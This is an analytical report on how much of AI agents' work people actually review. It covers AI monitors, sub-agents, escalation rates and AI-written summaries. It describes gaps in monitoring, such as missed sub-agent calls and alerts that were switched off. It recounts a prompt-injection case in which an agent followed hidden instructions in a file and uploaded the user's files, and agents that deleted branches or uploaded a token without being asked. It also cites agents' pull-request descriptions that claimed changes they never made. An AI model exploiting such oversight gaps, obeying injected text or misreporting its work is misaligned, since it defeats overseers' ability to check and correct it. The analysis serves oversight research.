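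In a project that requires one approval, GitHub's rule for its coding agent means that a developer who asks Copilot for a change, reads it carefully and approves it still needs somebody else's approval. But if she has a terminal agent write the change and submits it unread under her own name, Copilot's approval can be enough, in which case the project meets its review requirement without any person having read the code.

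Scorecard does not count AI reviews because, according to its documentation, a bot's review gives no confidence that a second person understands the change, for example if its author becomes unavailable. Even an AI that found every bug would not count. SLSA calls for a second person mainly to protect against an insider who acts alone. An AI reviewer might notice malicious code, but the insider might be able to change its instructions or switch it off.

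Companies that mainly want fewer defects therefore have a reason to count AI reviews, while those that want shared knowledge or protection from insiders have a reason not to. Both need separate totals for human and AI reviews. If a company merges 1,000 requests, of which colleagues approve 400 and Copilot alone approves another 500, its review coverage is 90% by GitHub's approval requirement and 40% by Amplifying's rule.

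## Steps in agent work that no person sees

A reviewer can read every line of a pull request without learning which files the agent opened, which commands it ran, or whether it sent anyone a message. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to produce one pull request, and many of them leave no trace in it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people follow these steps. It uses two sources of data, and the same unit could not be counted in both. For agents that customers run through Anthropic's programming interface, only single tool calls could be counted, and the paper uses a random sample of 998,481. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, work could be followed from start to finish, so turns and sessions could be counted.

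| What Anthropic measured | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from an agent with at least one safeguard | Tool call | 80% |
| Has a person in the loop in some way | Tool call | 73% |
| Cannot be reversed | Tool call | 0.8% |
| Has human involvement, on the simplest tasks | Tool call | 87% |
| Has human involvement, on highly complex tasks | Tool call | 67% |
| Runs with every action approved automatically | Claude Code session | about 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
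| Ends in an interruption by the user | Claude Code turn | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

### What each unit hides

Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and the rest came from fields such as customer service, sales and finance. None of the first five percentages is a share of tasks. Agents that make many calls appear in the sample more often, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a few long tasks, like the task of 910 actions in the first section, can dominate a percentage.

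The 80% figure also describes agents more than calls. An agent that must ask permission before sending an email has a safeguard, so if it makes 500 calls, all of them can count toward the 80% even if only one sent an email. This resembles the any-part rule. The 73% figure has a similar weakness, because a person can be "in the loop in some way" without having seen a particular call.

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample, and the share would be higher if counted by turn, session or long task. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off about 10 actions on average. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible and were spread at random, 8% of turns, 27% of sessions and 80% of tasks with 200 calls would contain at least one. These conversions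 are rough. Customers' agents may behave differently from Claude Code, and irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the shares.

Data on turns and sessions show how people supervise an agent over time, but only in one product, used mostly for programming. They also don't show how much happens inside each unit. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute turn counts as one turn, although it lasts about as long as 60 median turns. Duration doesn't measure the number of steps either, because an agent can spend much of its time waiting. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

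Long turns also get less attention. In Jellyfish Research's data, 83% of the longest turns had people active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. The firm calls this measure supervision, but it can't distinguish between stopping the agent and giving it more information.

The last two rows of the table use different units, so it is hard to tell whether experienced users see more of the agent's work or less. In 100 sessions of four turns and 40 actions each, new users would approve everything automatically in 20, leaving 80 sessions (3,200 actions) in which Claude Code might still ask for approval. Experienced users would leave 60 sessions (2,400 actions), but they would interrupt 36 turns, compared with 20 for new users. We can't tell whether the 16 extra interruptions make up for the 800 fewer actions on which Claude Code might ask, because that depends on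 how much the experienced users were watching, which neither row measures.

Imprecise wording can make the comparison worse. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of "work steps" pass without intervening. These steps are turns, but a reader who took them for single actions would expect about 90 interruptions in every 1,000 actions. At 10 actions per turn, the true number is about nine.

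Both Claude Code rows cover only interactive sessions. Many people also start Claude Code from a script, with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic's study of expertise leaves out these runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. According to Anthropic's documentation, they now start in a mode that refuses any action needing approval, unless the developer has approved it through a rule or another program. A person may have written the rule, but nobody is asked about the action when it happens.

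### How reliable the labels are

Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting customers' data, so no person read the 998,481 calls. Claude classified each one after reading its context, including the earlier conversation. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but sometimes wrong when it found one. A transcript may contain text written by a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer's message that the agent is screening for abuse.

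If nearly all the errors go in this direction, the 73% is too high. If one in ten of the "person involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%, and if one in four were wrong, it would be about 55%. The 87% and the 67% are too high for the same reason, and Anthropic advises reading them as upper bounds.

A separate footnote to the study gives 80% as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight, because Claude often overestimated human involvement. But the 80% counts calls from agents with at least one safeguard, and a safeguard can be a restriction on permissions that involves no person. The figure for human involvement is 73%, which would be a tighter limit. The footnote could therefore lead readers to quote the wrong row of the table for human oversight.

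The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible to Claude. A customer's staff may check an agent's work afterwards in their own software, where Anthropic can't observe it, so the true share of reviewed actions could be above 73% even if every label were correct.

Counts of rare categories are especially sensitive to labelling errors. If Claude mislabelled just one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000 irreversible calls. It could also have missed some irreversible calls. The researchers couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspected that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

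### Three kinds of intermediate step

A company that wants to know which steps its reviewers miss can sort them by where their effects end up.

Some steps change the final product. When an agent edits a file, a reviewer can read the edit in the pull request. She doesn't see every version the agent tried, but she sees everything that remains. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, so that the user can read all the changes at the end.

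Other steps act outside the product, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting something. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took initiative the user had not intended. One agent deleted branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. In each case, a reviewer could have approved the code without learning what the agent had done.

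In the remaining steps, the agent reads without changing anything, as when it opens a file, searches a database or looks at a web page. Running a test usually belongs here too. There are many of these steps, and people seldom look at them individually. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code originally let the agent read without asking and required approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network.

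The same command can count as different kinds of step depending on what it acts on. In the mode where a person reads the changes at the end, Claude Code deletes files in the working folder without asking. The deletion appears in the list of changes if version control tracks the file, but deleting an untracked file, such as a set of notes, doesn't appear there and becomes an outside effect. Failed actions are also easy to misclassify. A migration that the database rejected has no effect, but a reviewer would want to know about it, so it makes sense to classify a step by what it would have done if it had worked.

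Reviewing the final product covers only the tool calls that changed code. Suppose that, of the 10,000 tool calls in the invented week, 3,900 changed code, 100 had outside effects and 6,000 only read information. Suppose also that the reviewer now reads every pull request in full.

| What she checks | All calls | Calls that change code or act outside | Calls that act outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pull request | 39% | 97.5% | 0% |
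| Every pull request and 100 calls that only read | 40% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Every pull request and all 100 outside actions | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same coverage of all calls, although she has checked every email and payment in one and none in the other. The 100 outside actions are too few to move the overall percentage by more than a point. A separate figure for each kind of call shows the difference, and takes little extra work once the company has sorted the calls.

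One way to leave out the minor steps is to count only those that matter. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents for molecular research, proposes a human-intervention rate:

mandatory human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential workflow decisions

A gate is a point where the work can't continue until a person acts. If the invented company put a gate before each of the 100 outside actions and nowhere else, its rate would be 100% counting only those actions as consequential, and 2.5% counting the 3,900 code changes too. The paper uses the rate to compare how much systems depend on people, so a low rate in that comparison can mean that a system is more autonomous rather than neglected.

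Reads matter more than a count of consequential decisions suggests. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring the risk of AI agents, gives its lowest score to an agent that only retrieves information, with no action following from it, and its highest to one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. The condition that no action follows is important. In one case that Anthropic describes, a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, read the file, followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The software's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address. Because reading a file can lead to actions like these, Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a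 guide for security chiefs, starts its assessment of an agent by asking what untrusted content the agent takes in.

A log of the files an agent opened can also show what it failed to do. If an agent writes a report on 60 contracts after opening only 40, a person may not be able to tell from the report, but the log would show it.

### Work handed to sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its job to a *sub-agent*, a separate AI agent that it starts. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent. Someone who reads the parent's whole conversation therefore sees the task and the final message, but not the tool calls or their results.

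Suppose a parent agent makes 10 tool calls, five of which start sub-agents that make 40 calls each, for a total of 210 calls. A person who reads every line of the parent's conversation has met the all-parts rule for that conversation, but has seen only 10 of the 210 calls, or about 5%. The company could report either 100% or 5%, depending on whether its definition of a transcript includes the sub-agents.

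Anthropic states that sub-agents work within a single session, so a session counts once whether the agent started no sub-agents or fifty. Turns can get shorter as the amount of work grows, because sub-agents can work at the same time. Five sub-agents that each work for ten minutes in parallel do 50 minutes of work in a ten-minute turn.

A sub-agent's edits still reach the pull request, so reviewing the product covers them as before. An email sent by the sub-agent does not appear in the product, and appears in the parent's conversation only if the sub-agent mentions it in its final message. The sub-agent's reads are hidden as well, although the parent may base decisions on them. The person then relies on the parent's account of the sub-agent's account (a later section covers such summaries).

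Approval rules can also have gaps, because each sub-agent has its own tool access and permissions. A company that requires a person to approve every outside action needs to confirm that the rule covers sub-agents, and to count those actions from the tools' records. A mail server, for example, records a message whichever agent sent it.

### Approving each action or being ready to step in

Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as people can intervene when it matters. It interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore warns lawmakers against requiring approval of every action, because it expects such a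 rule to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The best evidence for this view is how badly approval works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A more informative test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

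The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also ran the study to justify replacing those prompts. But the true catch rate would have to be far above 5% for approval of every action to look like a strong protection. If the invented company's reviewer caught dangerous commands at the testers' overall rate, she would have stopped about one in seven of the dangerous calls among her 500 approval decisions.

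People seem to pay more attention to larger units of work. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. These rates don't measure caught errors, because a user may reject a sound plan when she wants something else. But the difference fits Anthropic's study of expertise, which found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions. The steps that nobody sees are mostly execution steps.

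In its post on containing Claude, Anthropic writes that relying on users' readiness to intervene is also fallible, because it works only if they are technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has gone off course. Anthropic expects this method to be much less effective when many agents work together. An ordinary turn also leaves users little time to notice a problem. Ten actions in 45 seconds is one every four or five seconds, though this is only a rough guide because it combines an average with a median. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the result before releasing it.

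The evidence that experienced users are watching is also indirect. Interruptions may rise because these users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. Some of the change may come from the product's settings, which required manual approval by default at the time. Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These pauses give a person a chance to inspect the work, but the agent chooses when they happen. Only 11% of the pauses were requests for approval or confirmation before an action.

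A more basic problem for calculating review coverage is that a user's readiness to intervene leaves no record. If a turn ends without an interruption, the user may have read every step or none of them. A company could truthfully claim that people were able to intervene in 100% of its agents' actions, even if nobody watched any of them. Counting the actions that a person saw at least requires the company to identify them.

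Researchers also disagree on how far apart the two methods are. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes five roles that a user can take, from operator, who commands each sub-task, to observer, who monitors an agent that works fully on its own. Approver comes just before observer, so a user who switches from approving to monitoring moves to the end of the scale. *Recursive Governance* also has five levels but puts the two methods at the beginning. At level 1 a person approves every action. At level 2 the action goes ahead after a set time unless she intervenes. At level 3 she reads combined logs once a day, and at level 5 no person reviews individual actions. A company could count the actions at each level separately, which would show how much of its "oversight" consisted of actions that went ahead because nobody objected in time.

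A company can count every action without having a person approve each one. A person can inspect reversible actions afterwards, from a log, but has to approve or stop an irreversible one before it happens. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, sessions of 40 actions would need such an approval about once every three sessions, far fewer prompts than the testers saw. The software would first have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. Even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, the testers let through about five in six of the dangerous commands.

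## When every action is monitored by AI and few are seen by people

No person could follow every step of thousands of agents, but an *AI monitor* can. This is an AI system that reads another AI system's work and flags or blocks parts of it. A company that uses one on every action can truthfully claim to monitor 100% of its agents' actions, whether its staff look at half of those actions or at none.

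In September 2026, alongside its index of AI-led work, Anthropic published figures on both kinds of checking. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked all their actions before execution, usually within seconds. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same figures. A separate offline system examines the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week.

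### Working out the total

To turn 50 cases a week into a coverage figure, one needs the number of transcripts the offline system examines. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, so

transcripts examined = transcripts flagged ÷ share flagged

This gives 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million a week, or 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million. If each case is one transcript, a person sees one in every 1 to 2 million transcripts through this route. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the same figures and gets about 0.0001% or less.

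The table puts all the figures on a weekly basis by dividing August's totals by the 4.4 weeks in the month.

| Step | Who does it | Number a week | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a decision before execution | AI | about 226 million | 100% of decisions |
| Block a decision | AI | about 4,800 | 0.002% of decisions |
| Flag a transcript afterwards | AI | about 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts |
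| Look at an escalated case | People | about 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% of transcripts |

Anthropic could not close this gap by hiring reviewers. At one minute per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take nearly 21,000 people working 40 hours each. Reading only the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about 42 people and raise human coverage to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

The result also depends on what Anthropic counts as a transcript or a case. If the online and offline systems cover the same work, the average transcript contains only two to five decisions, whereas a typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. A transcript might therefore be a piece of a session, such as one sub-agent's run, or the two systems might cover different work. If a task produces 100 transcripts on average and the 50 cases come from 50 different tasks, people would have inspected one task in every 10,000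 to 20,000 under the any-part rule. A case might also combine several transcripts. If each case held 20 transcripts, people would see 1,000 transcripts a week, or one in every 50,000 to 100,000.

### What the 50 cases leave out

People at Anthropic also see agents' work in other ways. Engineers read code that agents have written, and researchers read agents' answers to their instructions. An engineer whose agent is blocked may look at what it was trying to do. The 50 cases leave these out and cover only one route by which work reaches a person, so *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* goes too far when it concludes that staff review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

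People could see many more transcripts through the other routes and still cover little of the total. If 2,000 employees each followed 20 transcripts a week while directing their agents, they would see 40,000 transcripts, 800 times as many as the monitoring route delivers but only 0.04% to 0.08% of the weekly total. Their coverage of merged lines of code might be far higher, because most transcripts may never lead to a merged line.

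The 50 cases are also not random. If 40 transcripts in a week showed serious misconduct, people would see all of them if the monitors ranked them among the top 50, and none if the monitors ranked them all lower. Human coverage would be one in 1 to 2 million either way. To estimate how many serious cases the monitors rank too low, people would have to read some of the transcripts that the monitors did not escalate.

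Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. If the summaries and the 50 cases are the same kind of unit, people were reading about two-thirds more by September. But if the agents' output doubled in the same period, the share people saw fell by about a sixth.

### Whether "monitored" can count as "reviewed"

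A transcript that only an AI monitor has read does not belong in the numerator of review coverage, because no person has inspected it. There is a reasonable argument for including it, since people choose what the monitor looks for and the monitor doesn't tire as the testers in the previous section did. For catching dangerous commands, a monitor that checks every action might protect a company better than a person who checks a few. That is a good reason to publish the monitored share, but that share does not measure human review.

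One way to test an oversight figure is to ask how it would change if every reviewer took a week off while the agents kept running. Anthropic's online monitor would still check 100% of actions, but the number of cases people looked at would fall from 50 to zero. If a company counted a transcript as "overseen" when either a person or an AI had read it, its coverage would stay at 100%.

Wording can hide whether people or software did the reviewing. Business Today writes that Anthropic's offline system "reviews" the agents' activity and flags transcripts "for further review". A reader who assumed that people did the further review would think that staff read 100,000 transcripts a week, 2,000 times the reported number of cases. Mint avoids this confusion by writing "additional automated review". Anthropic presents the figures as a measure of its ability to "oversee and intervene" in agents' actions,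 a phrase that can cover both people and software.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the figures, names the variables Anthropic uses: coverage, latency (how long a check takes) and escalation rate. A company could publish all three even if no person had read anything, because coverage and latency can describe an AI's work, and an AI can escalate a transcript to another AI. To tell human review from monitoring, a reader has to check who or what did the reading. If a statement mentions only a "system", or says that the company "screens" or "analyses" everything, it is safest to assume that no person was involved.

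Some statements distinguish AI monitoring from human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a service in which automated systems analyse conversations that customers store in their own cloud accounts. The monitoring could cover every stored conversation, but neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review any of them, so Anthropic's human coverage is zero by design. When the system detects a potential threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst who reads only the case has not inspected the conversation. To do that, she would have to open it in her company's storage.

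### Which work the percentage covers

OpenAI has published a figure close to Anthropic's 100%. According to Help Net Security's June article, OpenAI monitored around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes later. Unlike the checks in Anthropic's figure, which happen before an action takes place, OpenAI's came too late to prevent it.

The denominators also differ. OpenAI's figure is a share of coding traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of that traffic goes unmonitored, but notes that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI did not count those evaluations as coding traffic, they could all go unmonitored without lowering the 99.9%. The paper also states that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of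 internal agent activity they monitor. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which covers only coding traffic.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports on tests that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, ran between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That is at least 100 times the unreviewed share OpenAI had reported, although the two figures may cover different periods and kinds of traffic. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults the testers found.

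By late October, OpenAI was describing its coverage differently, saying that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra it monitored every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools. This adds evaluations to the total but limits the claim to the most capable models. Diario TI also reports that, outside frontier training, alerts reached the people responsible only during working hours, and that OpenAI had switched these alerts off for internal Codex traffic. If working hours come to 40 a week, they cover 24% of the time an agent can run. A company can therefore monitor all of its traffic and send people alerts about only part of it.

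Anthropic's 100% figure covers only its most-used internal platform. According to Diario TI, Anthropic claimed in its August risk report, which had data up to 15 July, that most high-risk internal use took place on monitored surfaces, but it gave no percentages. Anthropic checked some other traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. Suppose a company monitors all 900,000 transcripts on one platform and samples 0.2% of the 100,000 on another. Monitoring covers 100% of the first platform, but across both platforms it covers 900,200 of 1,000,000 transcripts, or about 90%.

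Sub-agents can cause a similar gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that, in an earlier test, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring left out traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all sub-agent calls. Anthropic fixed the sub-agent error in less than 24 hours, according to Diario TI. In the previous section's example of a parent agent with five sub-agents, this error would leave about 95% of the calls unmonitored.

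People appear to see a larger share of agents' work at OpenAI than at Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories, or agent runs, were escalated for review, 10 to 200 times Anthropic's rate. But the higher share may only reflect a smaller total. If OpenAI escalated 50 cases a week, as Anthropic did, it would have had between 500,000 and 5 million trajectories a week, compared with Anthropic's 50 to 100 million transcripts.

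Such a small number of cases is plausible for OpenAI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the analysis behind Help Net Security's June article, uses public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a generic AI company. The company's monitors pass tens of cases a week to people, who review about that many. If that number stays fixed, the share of the agents' work that people review halves each time the agents' output doubles, even if AI still monitors all of it.

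### How much outside assessors can read

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The post argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged, because OpenAI gives assessors only what each evaluation needs.

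The size of a team and the length of its stay do not show how much work its members will see. Six assessors who did nothing but read, at half an hour per transcript, would finish 480 transcripts in a 40-hour week. This is almost ten times the number of cases that Anthropic's monitoring sends to people, but only about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of the transcripts produced that week.

Assessors who want to examine more transcripts must have a model read for them, and their access could then be stated in tokens. If an average transcript is 20,000 tokens long, a week of Anthropic's transcripts would total 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens. An assessor whose model could read 1 billion tokens a week would cover 50,000 transcripts, or 0.05% to 0.1% of them. A token allowance makes it easy to compare two assessors' access, but it measures only what a model reads. The six assessors could correctly report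 that they had examined 50,000 transcripts in a week when they had read 480 of them themselves.

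## Whether reading an AI-written summary counts as review

An assessor who has a model read 50,000 transcripts for her sees only what the model writes about them. The reviewer in the invented week was in a similar position, since she read the AI's closing summary of all 50 tasks but only one transcript. She reviewed 100% of the tasks if reading a summary counts as review, and 2% if it doesn't.

Whether reading an AI-written summary should count as review depends on three properties of the summary. It is *accurate* if its statements are true, *complete* if it leaves out nothing that matters to the reader, and *independent* if its writer is not the system that did the work.

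Suppose an agent runs 40 of a project's 200 tests, all 40 pass, and it deletes a folder of notes along the way. If it then writes "All tests pass", the summary is inaccurate. "I ran 40 of the 200 tests and they passed" is accurate but incomplete because it omits the deletion. If a different AI system had read the transcript and reported the same result, its summary would be independent but no more complete.

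A person can check a summary's accuracy by looking for each of its statements in the transcript. To check completeness, she has to start with the transcript and look for things missing from the summary. Links from the summary to the transcript speed up only the accuracy check, because an omitted event has no statement to link from.

### The most a reader of summaries can find

Suppose 5 of the 50 tasks contain a defect, and only 2 of those defects appear in the summaries. A reader who never misses anything will find 2. Adding a second reader, or giving the first one more time, doesn't help, because the other 3 defects are not on the page. In general,

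defects found ≤ defects present × share of defects that appear in the summaries

Here the limit is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the reader notices only 80% of what she is shown, she finds 1.6 on average.

A reader who catches every defect in the transcripts they read would need to read 20 of the 50, chosen at random, to find 2 defects on average. By this measure, reading all the summaries is equivalent to reading about 40% of the transcripts. At a minute per summary and an afternoon per transcript, it also takes 50 minutes instead of 20 afternoons.

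The two methods miss different defects, though. Random transcripts can contain any of the five, but the summaries may omit the same kind of event every week, such as emails that the agent treats as routine. Someone who reads only summaries will then never learn about those emails, while reading a few random transcripts each week will eventually turn one up.

Summaries of summaries lower the limit further. A sub-agent summarises its work for its parent agent, which then writes a summary for the user. If 60% of defects appear in the sub-agents' summaries, and the parent passes on 60% of those, the user can learn of at most 36%. In a research task that Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Transect*, the main agent started sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents produced 89% of the roughly 13 million tokens. A person who read only the main agent's closing summary would have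 seen most of that work only after it had been summarised at least twice.

### Estimating how much summaries leave out

A company can estimate how often its summaries are incomplete by reading the full transcripts of a random sample of tasks and comparing them with the summaries. Checking 10 of the reviewer's 50 tasks gives a very imprecise estimate. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true number in at least 95% of samples.

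| Incomplete summaries in the sample of 10 | Best estimate for all 50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 to 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 to 26 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 to 31 |

So a quarter of all the summaries could be incomplete even if the ten she checked were perfect. If she compared 25 tasks and found nothing missing, 5 of the other 25 summaries could still be incomplete.

The sample is even less useful for estimating what share of *defects* the summaries omit, because it contains so few defects. With 5 defective tasks in 50, a random sample of 10 contains one on average. It has a 31% chance of containing none, which gives no estimate, and a 43% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an estimate of either 0% or 100% when the true figure is 60%.

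A more efficient method is to take defects found in another way, such as through customer complaints, and check whether the summaries had disclosed them. If a company collects 30 such defects and 12 appeared in summaries, the estimated omission rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%. The known defects may not be typical, though. If customers complain mainly about faults the agent failed to notice, the estimate will be too high. A company could also plant defects, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval prompts.

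### What studies of AI summaries have found

Pull request descriptions are the most common AI-written summaries in software. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 descriptions by five agents with the code changes. They scored each pair on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording fit the kind of task. They found a strong mismatch in 406 requests, or 1.7%, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

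The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Two of the researchers classified 600 of the requests by hand. The score detected only 55% of the mismatches they identified, and 26% of the requests it flagged were false alarms. Applying those rates to the full set gives about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. The correction is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The researchers also left out partial mismatches, which may be the hardest for a reader to notice.

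In 45% of 432 partial and full mismatches, the agent claimed changes it had not made, which is a failure of accuracy. In 22% it understated the scope of the change, which is a failure of completeness. Another 19% were placeholders or unfinished text. The method finds omissions only when the description has too little detail for the size of the change. A description can match the code and still not mention a bug, so the 1.7% figure is a poor guide to how many defects a reader of descriptions would miss.

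Maintainers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests, compared with 80% of the others. Most of this gap comes from Copilot, so it may not mean that reviewers notice bad descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched requests. Maintainers accepted only 8 of those 234, some of which may have been drafts that Copilot never finished. For the other four agents combined, maintainers accepted 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the rest. It's unclear from the data whether those who accepted a mismatched request had read the code or only the description.

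*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes, more favourably, that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their code. It used language models to score how close each description was in meaning to the change. On one model the average was 0.94 for agents' pull requests and 0.93 for people's, and on another 0.83 and 0.78. A score like this measures whether a description is about the same subject as the code, so leaving out one change among twenty would barely lower it. Gong and colleagues also tried a similarity score, from a different model, and only 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

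Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a finding about a study's patients restated as a claim about patients in general, or a result turned into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the 100 summaries by ChatGPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

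AI summaries of full articles also contained broad conclusions more often than summaries by human experts, with an odds ratio of 4.85. If 30% of the human summaries were too broad, that would put the AI figure at about 68%, a little over twice as high. The results varied widely between models. Summaries by the Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals, while LLaMA 3.3 added broad conclusions in about 70% of cases. All ten models are now at least a year and a half old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The type of error is still relevant to agents' work, because a summary that drops the words "in the 40 tests I ran" turns a limited result into a general one without inventing any facts.

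The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI answers to questions about the news. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, accuracy in 20%, and missing context, the category closest to omission, in 14%.

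The 45% includes every answer with a significant problem in any part, so an answer with nine sound statements and one seriously wrong one counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. The raters were judging answers about their own organisations' news and knew the subject better than most readers would. That makes them good judges of accuracy, but an ordinary reader would have missed some of the problems they found. The EBU also cites BBC research in which slightly more than one in three UK adults expressed complete trust in the accuracy of AI summaries. Quality seems to be improving. In the part of the test that the BBC had run before, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

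None of these studies compared summaries of long agent runs with the transcripts. A pull request description covers one change and a scientific abstract fills half a page, but the transcript of a long run can fill hundreds of pages and include actions that don't show in the finished product, so omission rates for agents' closing summaries could be much higher than any figure above.

### How METR's investigators read 1,300 transcripts

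METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of people relying on AI summaries of very long work. It covers the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

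They could not have read it all. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 150 hours to read one. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total.

The investigators gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They had the model search every transcript twelve times, each time for a certain kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The analysis agents then studied the results, wrote reports and picked out snippets for people to inspect. The investigators read many of the agents' messages and excerpts from many transcripts. Analysis agents had chosen most of these excerpts, though some were random.

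This moved the bottleneck to reading the analysis. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches, including one for agents evading security checks.

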